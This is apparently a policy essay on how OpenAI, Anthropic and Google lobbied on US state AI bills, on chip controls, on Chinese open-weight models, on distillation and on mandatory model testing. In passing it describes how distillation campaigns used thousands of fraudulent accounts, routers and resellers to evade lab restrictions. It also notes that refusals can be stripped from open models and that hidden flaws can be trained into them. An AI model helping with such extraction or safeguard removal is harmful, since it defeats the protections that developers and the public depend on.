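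According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That is nearly true, though OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety plans that developers would have to write. It did not object to the plans themselves.

In the letter's only sentence on open models, OpenAI wrote that balancing open and closed models involves trade-offs connected with investment rules and export controls, which are "best managed by federal authorities". The federal government could use export controls to stop an American company from publishing weights, so the sentence is compatible with a federal restriction, though OpenAI didn't ask for one. Just before that sentence, OpenAI cited Altman's suggestion that the United States might share AI technology with allies and developing countries, which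 could mean API access as easily as weights.

Meta had published Llama 3.1 four weeks earlier, and Understanding AI judged it only slightly weaker than the leading closed models. OpenAI therefore opposed the bill just as an open competitor was catching up. The bill was also milder than the licences Altman had requested from the US Senate in 2023, since SB 1047 let developers assess their own models and required no permit. This does not prove goodwill towards open models. The bill would probably have covered OpenAI's own future models, and if OpenAI wanted both to avoid the bill's duties and to see a competitor burdened by them, it gave priority to avoiding them.

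*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) reported that Google told legislators SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Microsoft also wrote to legislators. BSA, a trade association founded by Microsoft, opposed the bill unless it was amended, and Microsoft's GitHub hosted a meeting with Wiener where defenders of open source spoke against the bill.

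These companies were on the same side as Meta, which had the most to lose. In a five-page letter in June, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet testing standards that did not yet exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open source. The Markup reported that Meta's main worry was that developers would stop publishing models for fear of being liable for what others did with them.

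### The changes Anthropic wanted

On 23 July, the day Meta published Llama 3.1, Anthropic (2024) stated its conditions for supporting the bill. It would support the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, might support it if the legislature made some of them, and would not support it as it stood.

Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, with its chief executive involved, and was still ambiguous in many places when Anthropic first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted developers of models costing over $100 million to publish safety plans of their own design. The state would act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to publish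 or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider whether the plan had been good enough.

The letter contained more than a dozen requests and did not mention open-source or open-weight models. The table gives the likely effects of the requests most relevant to such models.

| Anthropic's request | Effect on a publisher of large open models | Effect on Anthropic |
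|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Could usually publish without first satisfying the state that modified copies were safe | Could revise its own safety plan freely |
| Let officials raise the size threshold | More models could become exempt | Older or smaller models could become exempt |
| Share liability after a catastrophe if a poor safety plan contributed | Exposed to misuse it cannot see or stop | Exposed too, but able to monitor customers and cut them off |
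| Make the fine-tuner responsible once it spends $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Relief only from very expensive modifications | Little effect, since its weights are private |
| Replace court-ordered deletion of weights with secure storage | No use once others have copies | Keeps its most valuable asset |
| Drop the rule requiring uniform public prices for access | No effect unless it also sells access | Free to negotiate prices |

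The first two requests would have helped both open developers and Anthropic. The June text let a state body raise or lower the compute threshold, and Anthropic wanted officials to be able only to raise it. That request is especially hard to reconcile with a wish to suppress open models, because a lab hoping to bring more publishers under the bill would have kept the power to lower the threshold. The last two requests in the table, and another to narrow the protection for whistleblowers, would simply have eased Anthropic's own obligations.

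Of the requests, shared liability could have hurt open developers most. Anthropic defended it by contrasting AI with laptops. It argued that a court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the attack. AI developers, however, can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic said they have a duty to take reasonable steps against misuse. This argument is weaker for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals, and Anthropic did not discuss that difference.

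Suppose criminals use a model to attack a power grid and do $600 million of damage. Northgate, the invented seller of access, can show the court its monitoring records and its bans on suspicious customers. Fieldstone, the invented publisher, can show that it trained its model to refuse such requests and tested fine-tuned versions before release. Under Anthropic's proposal, Fieldstone would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the attack. Fieldstone would lose if best practice meant whatever the leading labs did, because it cannot monitor the people who use its model, but it might well win if the court compared it with other careful publishers. Anthropic didn't say which comparison it meant, so a cautious lawyer would advise Fieldstone to expect comparison with the leading labs, a risk very close to the one Meta had said it feared.

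Even so, Anthropic's version would have been less strict on Fieldstone than the June text, which prohibited the release outright if modified copies posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic noted that a company sceptical of catastrophic risks could choose not to guard against them, at its own risk. A lab that mainly wanted to stop Meta from publishing its next model would be unlikely to offer Meta that choice.

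### Anthropic's verdict and the governor's veto

On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee passed an amended bill. The amendments removed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury, and changed the legal standard for developers. Wiener said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Russell Wald of Stanford HAI still opposed the bill, saying the changes seemed designed to "appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities or open-source developers.

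Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom with its view of the bill on 21 August, the same day OpenAI wrote to Wiener. It considered the bill about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It welcomed the duty to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, and the incentive liability would give companies to make those plans effective. It still had doubts about mandatory audits and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Several of its other requests had failed, including those on whistleblowers and on identity checks for cloud customers.

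Anthropic's qualified support is consistent with either a concern for safety or a search for advantage. Anthropic wrote that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted the kind of plans the bill required, while some other companies had not. The bill would therefore have added less to Anthropic's costs than to those of a competitor without a plan. But Anthropic also accepted new audits and legal exposure, and it had spent the summer trying to reduce the burden on every developer the bill covered.

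The silence about open models in Anthropic's letter is harder to defend. Two days earlier, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had warned the Assembly's speaker that even the amended bill would push developers towards closed models. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI had said the bill would directly harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open-source technology (Mozilla, 2024). Anthropic listed the bill's drawbacks in detail and urged legislators to avoid "collateral damage", but it left this one out. It may have considered the harm small or justified by the risk, but a company weighing the bill's effects on everybody should have addressed the objection.

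Newsom vetoed the bill in September, as OpenAI had wanted, but he rejected its main argument. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he disagreed with those who said California had no role in addressing AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He also called for rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems.

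### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took up the part of SB 1047 that the labs disliked least. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an amendment limiting the bill to developers with both a sufficiently large model and more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare small start-ups. Developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but they would not need to be able to do so. A publisher of open weights could comply by truthfully describing what it did. Wiener said in a California State Senate press release that the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

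OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was doing both, so the request would have helped it, but an open developer that signed could have benefited too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. It called the threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but worried that it might miss some powerful models. In 2024 it had wanted officials to be able to raise the same threshold. The models most likely to fall below it were efficient ones, and by then many of these were Chinese and open, so the change of emphasis fits the accusation a little better than anything in Anthropic's letters on SB 1047. The change also fits the fact that compute had become a worse guide to ability, and Anthropic's support was not conditional on a lower threshold.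 Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Negotiations then brought the bill close to California's disclosure law before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law while asking for federal legislation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. OpenAI's support is weak evidence of its position on open models, because the final law lacked the provision that most threatened them and resembled a law OpenAI already had to follow.

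### Massachusetts and the request for one federal rule

The labs disagreed openly again in 2026. In July the Massachusetts Senate added AI provisions to an economic development bill. Outside evaluators would have to examine leading labs' frontier models at least every 120 days for risks of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred Illinois's law, under which an outside auditor checks once a year whether a lab follows its own safety guidelines and makes the required disclosures. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported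 that Google also disagreed with Anthropic.

OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. OpenAI warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared. Because Massachusetts could not use the findings to stop development, the delay would have to come mainly from carrying out the evaluations.

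The reasons that Ryan reports from the two companies have nothing to do with open weights. The proposal would also do little to hinder them. According to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese news summary, it covers only labs with annual revenue above $500 million, which leaves out most companies that give their models away. If Fieldstone were large enough to be covered and each evaluation cost the $5 million assumed earlier, three a year would cost $15 million, or 3% of the minimum revenue. An alarming result would hurt Fieldstone more than Northgate, because Northgate could withdraw its model, but Fieldstone could go on publishing.

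Any commercial advantage for Anthropic would therefore be mainly over other large labs, such as OpenAI and Google, if it could pass the evaluations more easily. Its support for outside evaluation is also less of a reversal than it looks, because in August 2024 it told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew which practices worked. OpenAI prefers the yearly audit simply because it would lighten OpenAI's own burden.

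The Massachusetts House omitted the AI provisions from its version. In early December the two chambers were still negotiating, with a deadline of 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

OpenAI has argued since 2024 that federal rules should replace this patchwork, while Anthropic has supported stricter state laws until there is a federal standard. The effect on open developers would depend on what replaced the state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that US Senate negotiators had drafted a bill to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the federal government to block unsafe models. Under the draft, Fieldstone would no longer have to follow several states' rules, which is the relief OpenAI wants for itself. But the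 federal government could forbid the release of Fieldstone's model, whereas Massachusetts could only publish a worrying report about it.

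## Requests aimed at Chinese developers: bans, chip controls and distillation

Neither California nor Congress can stop a company in China from publishing model weights online. This mattered little until January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released R1. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, and the closed labs were asking Washington for measures based on a developer's country, regardless of the size of its model.

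### Three ways to act against a foreign model

A government can ban people from using a foreign model. It can keep advanced chips from the developer so that the next model takes longer to train. It can also punish the developer for unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without the permission of the stronger model's owner.

Each of these measures would affect users of an open model differently. Suppose the invented ten-person firm that ranks job applicants runs a Chinese open-weight model on rented machines. A ban on use would force the firm to switch models, though a criminal with the same file could ignore the law. Chip limits would not affect the firm's copy, but the next version might arrive later or be less capable. With a distillation penalty, the firm could keep using its copy if the government only barred American companies from selling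 to the developer. Outlawing the use of distilled models would amount to a ban, and the firm would have no way to check what data went into its model.

A ban would also affect large companies. Airbnb and other American firms have moved customer support or internal programming to Chinese open models, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on China.

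### OpenAI's conditions for foreign data centres

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Several news outlets treated OpenAI's comment as a call for a ban. MLex titled its article *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI wanted the ban to cover governments, the military and intelligence services.

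The submission, signed by OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), contains no such request about governments or armies. It proposes banning Chinese models only in a list of security conditions for data centres in "Tier I countries". The tiers came from the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries by how freely they could buy American AI chips, with close allies at the top and China at the bottom. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers, admit many more countries to the first and abolish the caps on how much computing power a country could buy.

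In return, data centres in those countries might have to accept conditions. OpenAI wrote that these "could include" a ban on using Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and on using "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It gave intellectual property theft as an example of such a risk. Other possible conditions covered cybersecurity, ownership and dealings with Chinese military or intelligence services. Elsewhere, OpenAI asked the United States to coordinate global bans on "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party), but its only example was chips.

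It is unclear whether OpenAI meant every Chinese model or only those that violate privacy and create risks. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, also found it unclear whether "models" meant DeepSeek's API, its downloadable weights or both. OpenAI later explained that it wanted more countries to have American computing power, provided their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. That explanation, which is preserved in a reworded news report from All Global News, fits the submission better than the headlines do.

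Even so, the condition could have covered most business use of large Chinese models in these countries. R1 has 671 billion weights, too many for an ordinary office computer, so most companies that want to run it rent space in a data centre. Poland, for example, was in the second tier and might have moved up under OpenAI's plan. A student in Warsaw could still have run a small Chinese model on a laptop, but the hiring firm might have had to give up its Chinese model if it rented machines from a Polish data centre that used American chips.

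OpenAI gave several reasons for distrusting DeepSeek, but not all of them apply to open weights. It wrote that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app or API, but someone who runs the weights on their own machines sends DeepSeek no data. OpenAI also warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. This concern applies to open weights too, because a developer can train a hidden flaw into a model before publishing it.

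OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and other crimes. This is true of many open models, including American ones, once users have removed the refusals. If this justified a ban, it would justify banning Meta's models too, which OpenAI did not suggest. OpenAI raised the theft of intellectual property as well, but it did not explain how a downloaded model would lead to this, and its submission never mentions distillation.

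The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of academics who study internet policy, accused OpenAI of presenting protectionism "in democratic garb" and compared the request to campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. This criticism has more support in the text than a16z's 2024 complaint about the labs did. OpenAI named a competitor, described it as "freely available" as well as state-controlled, and suggested keeping Chinese models out of a group of countries where its own models would have been an obvious replacement.

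But the condition would have applied equally to a Chinese model with private weights, and an American publisher of open weights would have benefited from it. OpenAI wrote in the same section that the world needs both open and closed models, and that making open models readily available in Tier I countries would strengthen America's position. Five months later it published gpt-oss. By the definitions used here, OpenAI was asking for protection from Chinese competitors, not for a restriction on open-weight models as such.

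The proposal had little chance of taking effect. The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, so there were no tiers to attach the condition to. The Action Plan, released on 23 July, encouraged open-weight models.

### Anthropic and Google disagree about chips

Anthropic (2025) responded to the same White House consultation a week before OpenAI. It described R1 as "freely distributed online" and reported that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was plainly malicious. It also wrote that R1 was not capable enough to be a direct national security concern. Anthropic concluded from this that the government should be able to test powerful models quickly, whether foreign or domestic. Its national security recommendations do not include a ban on Chinese models.

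Anthropic's most detailed requests on China concerned chips. One was to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export limits. Anthropic acknowledged that the H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. But the H20 is very good at generating text, which matters in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1, so a ban would have targeted the technique behind the best-known Chinese open model.

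Anthropic also worried about smuggling. The diffusion rule let buyers in second-tier countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic asked for a lower limit. It wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 chips, and it asked for more funding for the agency that enforces export controls.

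The size of that exemption mattered for open-weight developers because some of them train models with relatively little compute. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 1,700 chips could complete that training run in about 51 days, though failed experiments would add to the total. A single order that needed no license and reached China could have been enough to train one of the best open models of 2025, so Anthropic had good reason to object to the exemption if the controls were to work at all.

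These requests would slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights. If Moonshot AI put its next Kimi model behind an API, it would still face the same chip restrictions. Chip controls are therefore a poor way to suppress open release, though people who rely on Chinese open models would still have fewer good ones.

The controls also do little harm to Anthropic's business. It sells no chips and does not offer Claude in China, and chips that Chinese companies cannot buy may become available to American ones. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so it has a financial reason to oppose them. OpenAI also supported strict controls on China, and suggested extending them to more of the chips used for reinforcement learning and running models.

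Anthropic's submission recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", which could have affected American open-weight developers. Anyone in the world can download published weights, so restricting their export would mean forbidding the developer to publish them. Anthropic did not say which weights it meant, but it probably had theft in mind, because the diffusion rule it was discussing exempted published weights and the surrounding text is about adversaries acquiring American technology. It could have avoided the doubt by explicitly asking to keep the exemption. OpenAI was more relaxed about exports and wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should help American models spread abroad.

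Google agreed with Anthropic that the agency enforcing export controls needed adequate resources, but it was warier of the controls themselves. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for "balanced" export controls and complained that the diffusion rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies, which include Google. It mentioned Chinese organisations as holders of American patents, but made no request about Chinese models or open weights. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and developers to be free of responsibility for what customers do with their products, both of which would have lightened its own duties.

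Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) asked the Commerce Department in April to maintain and strengthen the chip controls. The administration blocked H20 sales to China that month but decided in July to allow them again. After the Action Plan came out, Anthropic praised much of it but wrote that strict export controls were still needed. It made similar arguments in 2026, and by then was also arguing that Chinese companies were using Claude to train competing models.

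### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, described distillation in 2015 as a way to make small models from large ones. A language model produces text by giving each possible next word a probability. For the sentence "The patient has a fever and a", a large model might give "cough" 60%, "headache" 20% and "rash" 10%. A small model trained on ordinary text learns only from the word the writer chose. Training it on the large model's probabilities also teaches it how plausible the other words were, so it learns more from each example.

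Someone distilling a competitor's model through an API usually gets only the finished text. They write many prompts, perhaps difficult programming tasks, and save the answers along with any reasoning the model shows. Then they train their own model to produce the same answers to the same prompts. The weaker model can learn useful habits, such as checking its work, without its developer having to discover how to teach them.

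Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, and notes that labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Companies often do this to run a model on a phone (Fortune, 2025). The labs object when another company uses their models without permission to build a competitor, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service.

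Stealing a model's weights would copy the model, but a company that distilled it, even on the scale described in Anthropic's largest complaint, would still have to do nearly all the ordinary training itself. That complaint concerns 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 28.8 billion tokens, under 0.2% of the text used to train Kimi K2. The answers could still be valuable in the last stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. CNAS (2026), from a US security think tank, notes that distillation can help at several stages of training.

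### What the labs told officials

OpenAI's complaint began soon after DeepSeek released R1. According to Fortune, Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. According to Mahmood (2026), who testified to a House committee on China for the America First Policy Institute, the committee concluded later in 2025 that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1.

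OpenAI sent that committee a memo on 12 February 2026 and published it. According to FDD's brief, the memo alleged that DeepSeek employees had hidden behind third-party routers, services that pass requests on to a model, to evade OpenAI's restrictions. It also accused DeepSeek of using unauthorised resellers to develop more sophisticated methods of distillation. Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI warned that a company that copies a model's abilities often leaves out its safeguards. Neither account mentions a request for sanctions or for a ban on DeepSeek's models.

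Anthropic made its own accusation public on 23 February, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three American labs began sharing information about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

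Anthropic made the most specific request in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. According to a news report on Euronext, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had run a new campaign between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic thought the campaign would help China match Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

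The figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send that many, so Anthropic would have to find the pattern across thousands of accounts that each look ordinary. A competitor that Anthropic locks out can also try OpenAI or Google next, so it is useful for the labs to share information. But competing companies can break antitrust law by agreeing on which customers to refuse.

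According to RANE (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, Anthropic asked in the letter for Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that labs could share information about detecting and preventing distillation. Clearer antitrust rules would relieve the labs of a legal risk and make unauthorised distillation harder, without affecting open models trained on other data. But if the labs shared a list of suspicious customers, a mistaken entry could cut an innocent start-up off from all three companies at once, and the start-up might never learn why.

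Anthropic again linked chips to distillation in a paper on AI leadership in 2028. It asked policymakers to tighten controls on computing power and "disrupt" Chinese efforts to distil American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic repeated the argument in July 2026. "Disrupt" could cover anything from technical help to sanctions, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic asked for open models to be penalised.

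### Officials propose penalties

Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls did not cover distillation, even when a company did it at scale and without permission. Opening thousands of fake accounts breaks a contract, but an American lab would have trouble enforcing it in China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. According to CNAS, the bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation by "entities of concern". Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the same committee about distillation from China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The labs therefore supplied evidence for the bill, but it is unclear whether they also asked for its penalties.

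The White House has also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, named China among the countries where this was happening. ASIS International reports two of his concerns: distilled models could undercut American products on price, and distillers could deliberately remove safeguards. In July, after Moonshot published Kimi K3, the administration accused it of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. The Treasury secretary, the US trade representative and a State Department official also alleged intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

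Anthropic's February complaint named Moonshot, but it came five months before K3, so it can't by itself show that K3 copied Fable. Proving that would require connecting Fable's answers, which Anthropic could provide from its records, with K3's training data, which Moonshot has.

In a post quoted by Axios, Kratsios condemned large-scale, covert distillation meant to steal American technology, but he did not object to open weights. He wrote that "legitimate" distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". In his post of 27 July, Amodei opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models.

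On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). They made the accusation in an advisory, which carries no penalty but may make cautious companies hesitate to use those developers' models.

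Other proposals were milder than the theft bill. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October, members of both parties proposed that NIST write guidance on countering foreign distillation. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), one sponsor said that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation. The labs make almost exactly the same commercial complaint, but guidance on protecting an API would not restrict anyone's weights.

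According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the US government had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. American suppliers generally need a licence to send controlled technology to a company on that list, so a listing could make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips or software. An American business could still download Kimi K3. The administration had also not issued a general policy on distillation. In Zhou's view, technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models were taking the place of a general ban.

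### Could penalties hit independent developers?

Critics worry that a penalty for distillation could also catch people who built their models honestly. Outsiders can't easily tell from a model's weights where its training data came from. A model may sound like Claude because its developer collected Claude's answers to train it, or because it trained on the many web pages where people have posted those answers. If the law treated resemblance as proof of distillation, nearly any new model could come under suspicion, and open models would be the easiest to accuse because anyone can examine them.

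The best evidence of distillation is in the closed labs' own account records, which gives the labs influence over their competitors even if they never ask for a penalty. The distillation complaints are a clear example of the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. In early 2025, officials had a theory about DeepSeek. By the summer of 2026, they had dates, company names and allegations of millions of exchanges, mostly supplied by the companies that stood to gain if officials acted.

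A broad law against any unauthorised training on a closed model's outputs could also affect American researchers. In March 2023 a Stanford research group made a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, for a few hundred dollars. Such a law could have covered the group and everyone who later built on Alpaca. Fortune (2026) raised a similar question about Anthropic's February complaint, asking where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

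OpenAI is also in an awkward position to complain about training without permission. In its March 2025 submission, it asked the government to protect its ability to train on copyrighted works, arguing that models learn patterns and create something new. A distiller could argue much the same. The labs can answer that reading a published book differs from opening thousands of fake accounts to build a direct substitute. The real differences are the deception and the competition, but a law that punished only those would leave much ordinary distillation unpunished.

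Just Security published an argument for treating the Chinese campaigns as theft. On this view, distillation lets a rival state's companies avoid much of the cost of research and get around limits on chips, whether or not they publish the resulting models. The labs' complaints fit this view, since they are about fake accounts, evaded restrictions and access from China, and Alibaba, the target of the largest complaint, keeps some of its models private.

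The theft bill's reference to "entities of concern" would also protect Stanford, but it would do less for an honest developer in Beijing. That developer would want the law to require evidence of fraudulent access and give the accused a chance to respond. It would also want the penalty to fall on the company, because a ban on using the weights would punish thousands of people who had no part in the distillation. If Anthropic and OpenAI supported limits like these, they would lose little protection against real theft, and people would have much less reason to suspect that they want open competitors gone.

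How much penalties for distillation could slow Chinese open models depends on how much distillation has contributed to their progress, which is disputed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap with American models is narrowing (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If those two people are right, Chinese models built without distillation would still compete with Claude and ChatGPT, and a lab that wanted to eliminate that competition would need restrictions beyond penalties for distillation.

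The labs can also make distillation harder without any new law. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Stricter identity checks would stop some fake accounts but also drive away some real customers. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October. One of them stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. This gives legitimate customers less flexibility but doesn't affect developers who train open models without Claude.

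## Mandatory testing before release, for open and closed models alike

In the summer of 2026 the closed labs also proposed that outsiders test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, ideally before release, regardless of the developer's nationality. OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. Google DeepMind's chief executive published a personal plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, 2026), on 14 July.

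This was a change of position for Anthropic. A year earlier, the company's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) asked only that large developers publish their safety plans and test results. It warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because testing methods go out of date within months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that disclosure was no longer enough because Mythos Preview had since shown that frontier models were a real danger to cybersecurity.

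The labs also had a more practical reason to want a test. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of the models the government froze in June, with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at launch to avoid the same treatment. A company that expects officials to intervene anyway may prefer a published test with a deadline, whatever it thinks of open models.

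### What each proposal would require

OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to run the tests. Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Hassabis based his on FINRA, an industry-funded private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
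|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The "most capable"; no figure given | Those trained with over 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Those that reach set scores on regularly updated benchmarks |
| Tester | CAISI | An independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | An industry-funded standards body, working with federal agencies |
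| Consequence of failure | The developer publishes the findings and its response, and may still release | Fines, a bar on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on existing ones | None stated while testing is voluntary; later, no release in the US market |
| Exempt | Less capable models | Smaller developers and models below the compute threshold | All models below the benchmark scores |
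| Open weights | No clause on testing them; the duty to secure weights covers only "unreleased" ones | No clause | Could be covered on the same terms as closed models; open-source representatives sit on the board |

OpenAI's plan would be the hardest to use against open models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". An open developer could publish a model that did badly in testing, as long as it disclosed the findings. The developer would still risk being sued over severe harm, and federal agencies could not use a frontier system that had skipped evaluation. Altman sounded stricter in the Financial Times, where,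 according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he argued for an American-led international forum that would use access to markets and frontier models to make companies comply.

OpenAI's word "unreleased" also matters. In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for strict security standards for stored weights, which could have made publishing them illegal. OpenAI's wording avoids that problem, but Anthropic's framework does not. It would require a security programme that protects model weights from outsiders and insiders, with no exception for weights the developer means to publish. The protection need only be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", so a regulator might well accept that stealing a file due to go online next week has no consequences, but the publisher would have to make that argument.

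One of the possible penalties Anthropic listed could also be harder on developers who publish their weights. If an evaluation found that a developer's model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could bar the developer from releasing further covered models until it corrected the violation. A company that offers its model through an API could do so by improving its filters, but a developer that had published the weights could not correct copies people had already downloaded, so on a literal reading the bar might never end. Anthropic offered this as one of several options, suggested that the agency might have to go through the courts, and wrote that governments could start with something lighter. Amodei takes a firmer position in his essay, calling for the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed".

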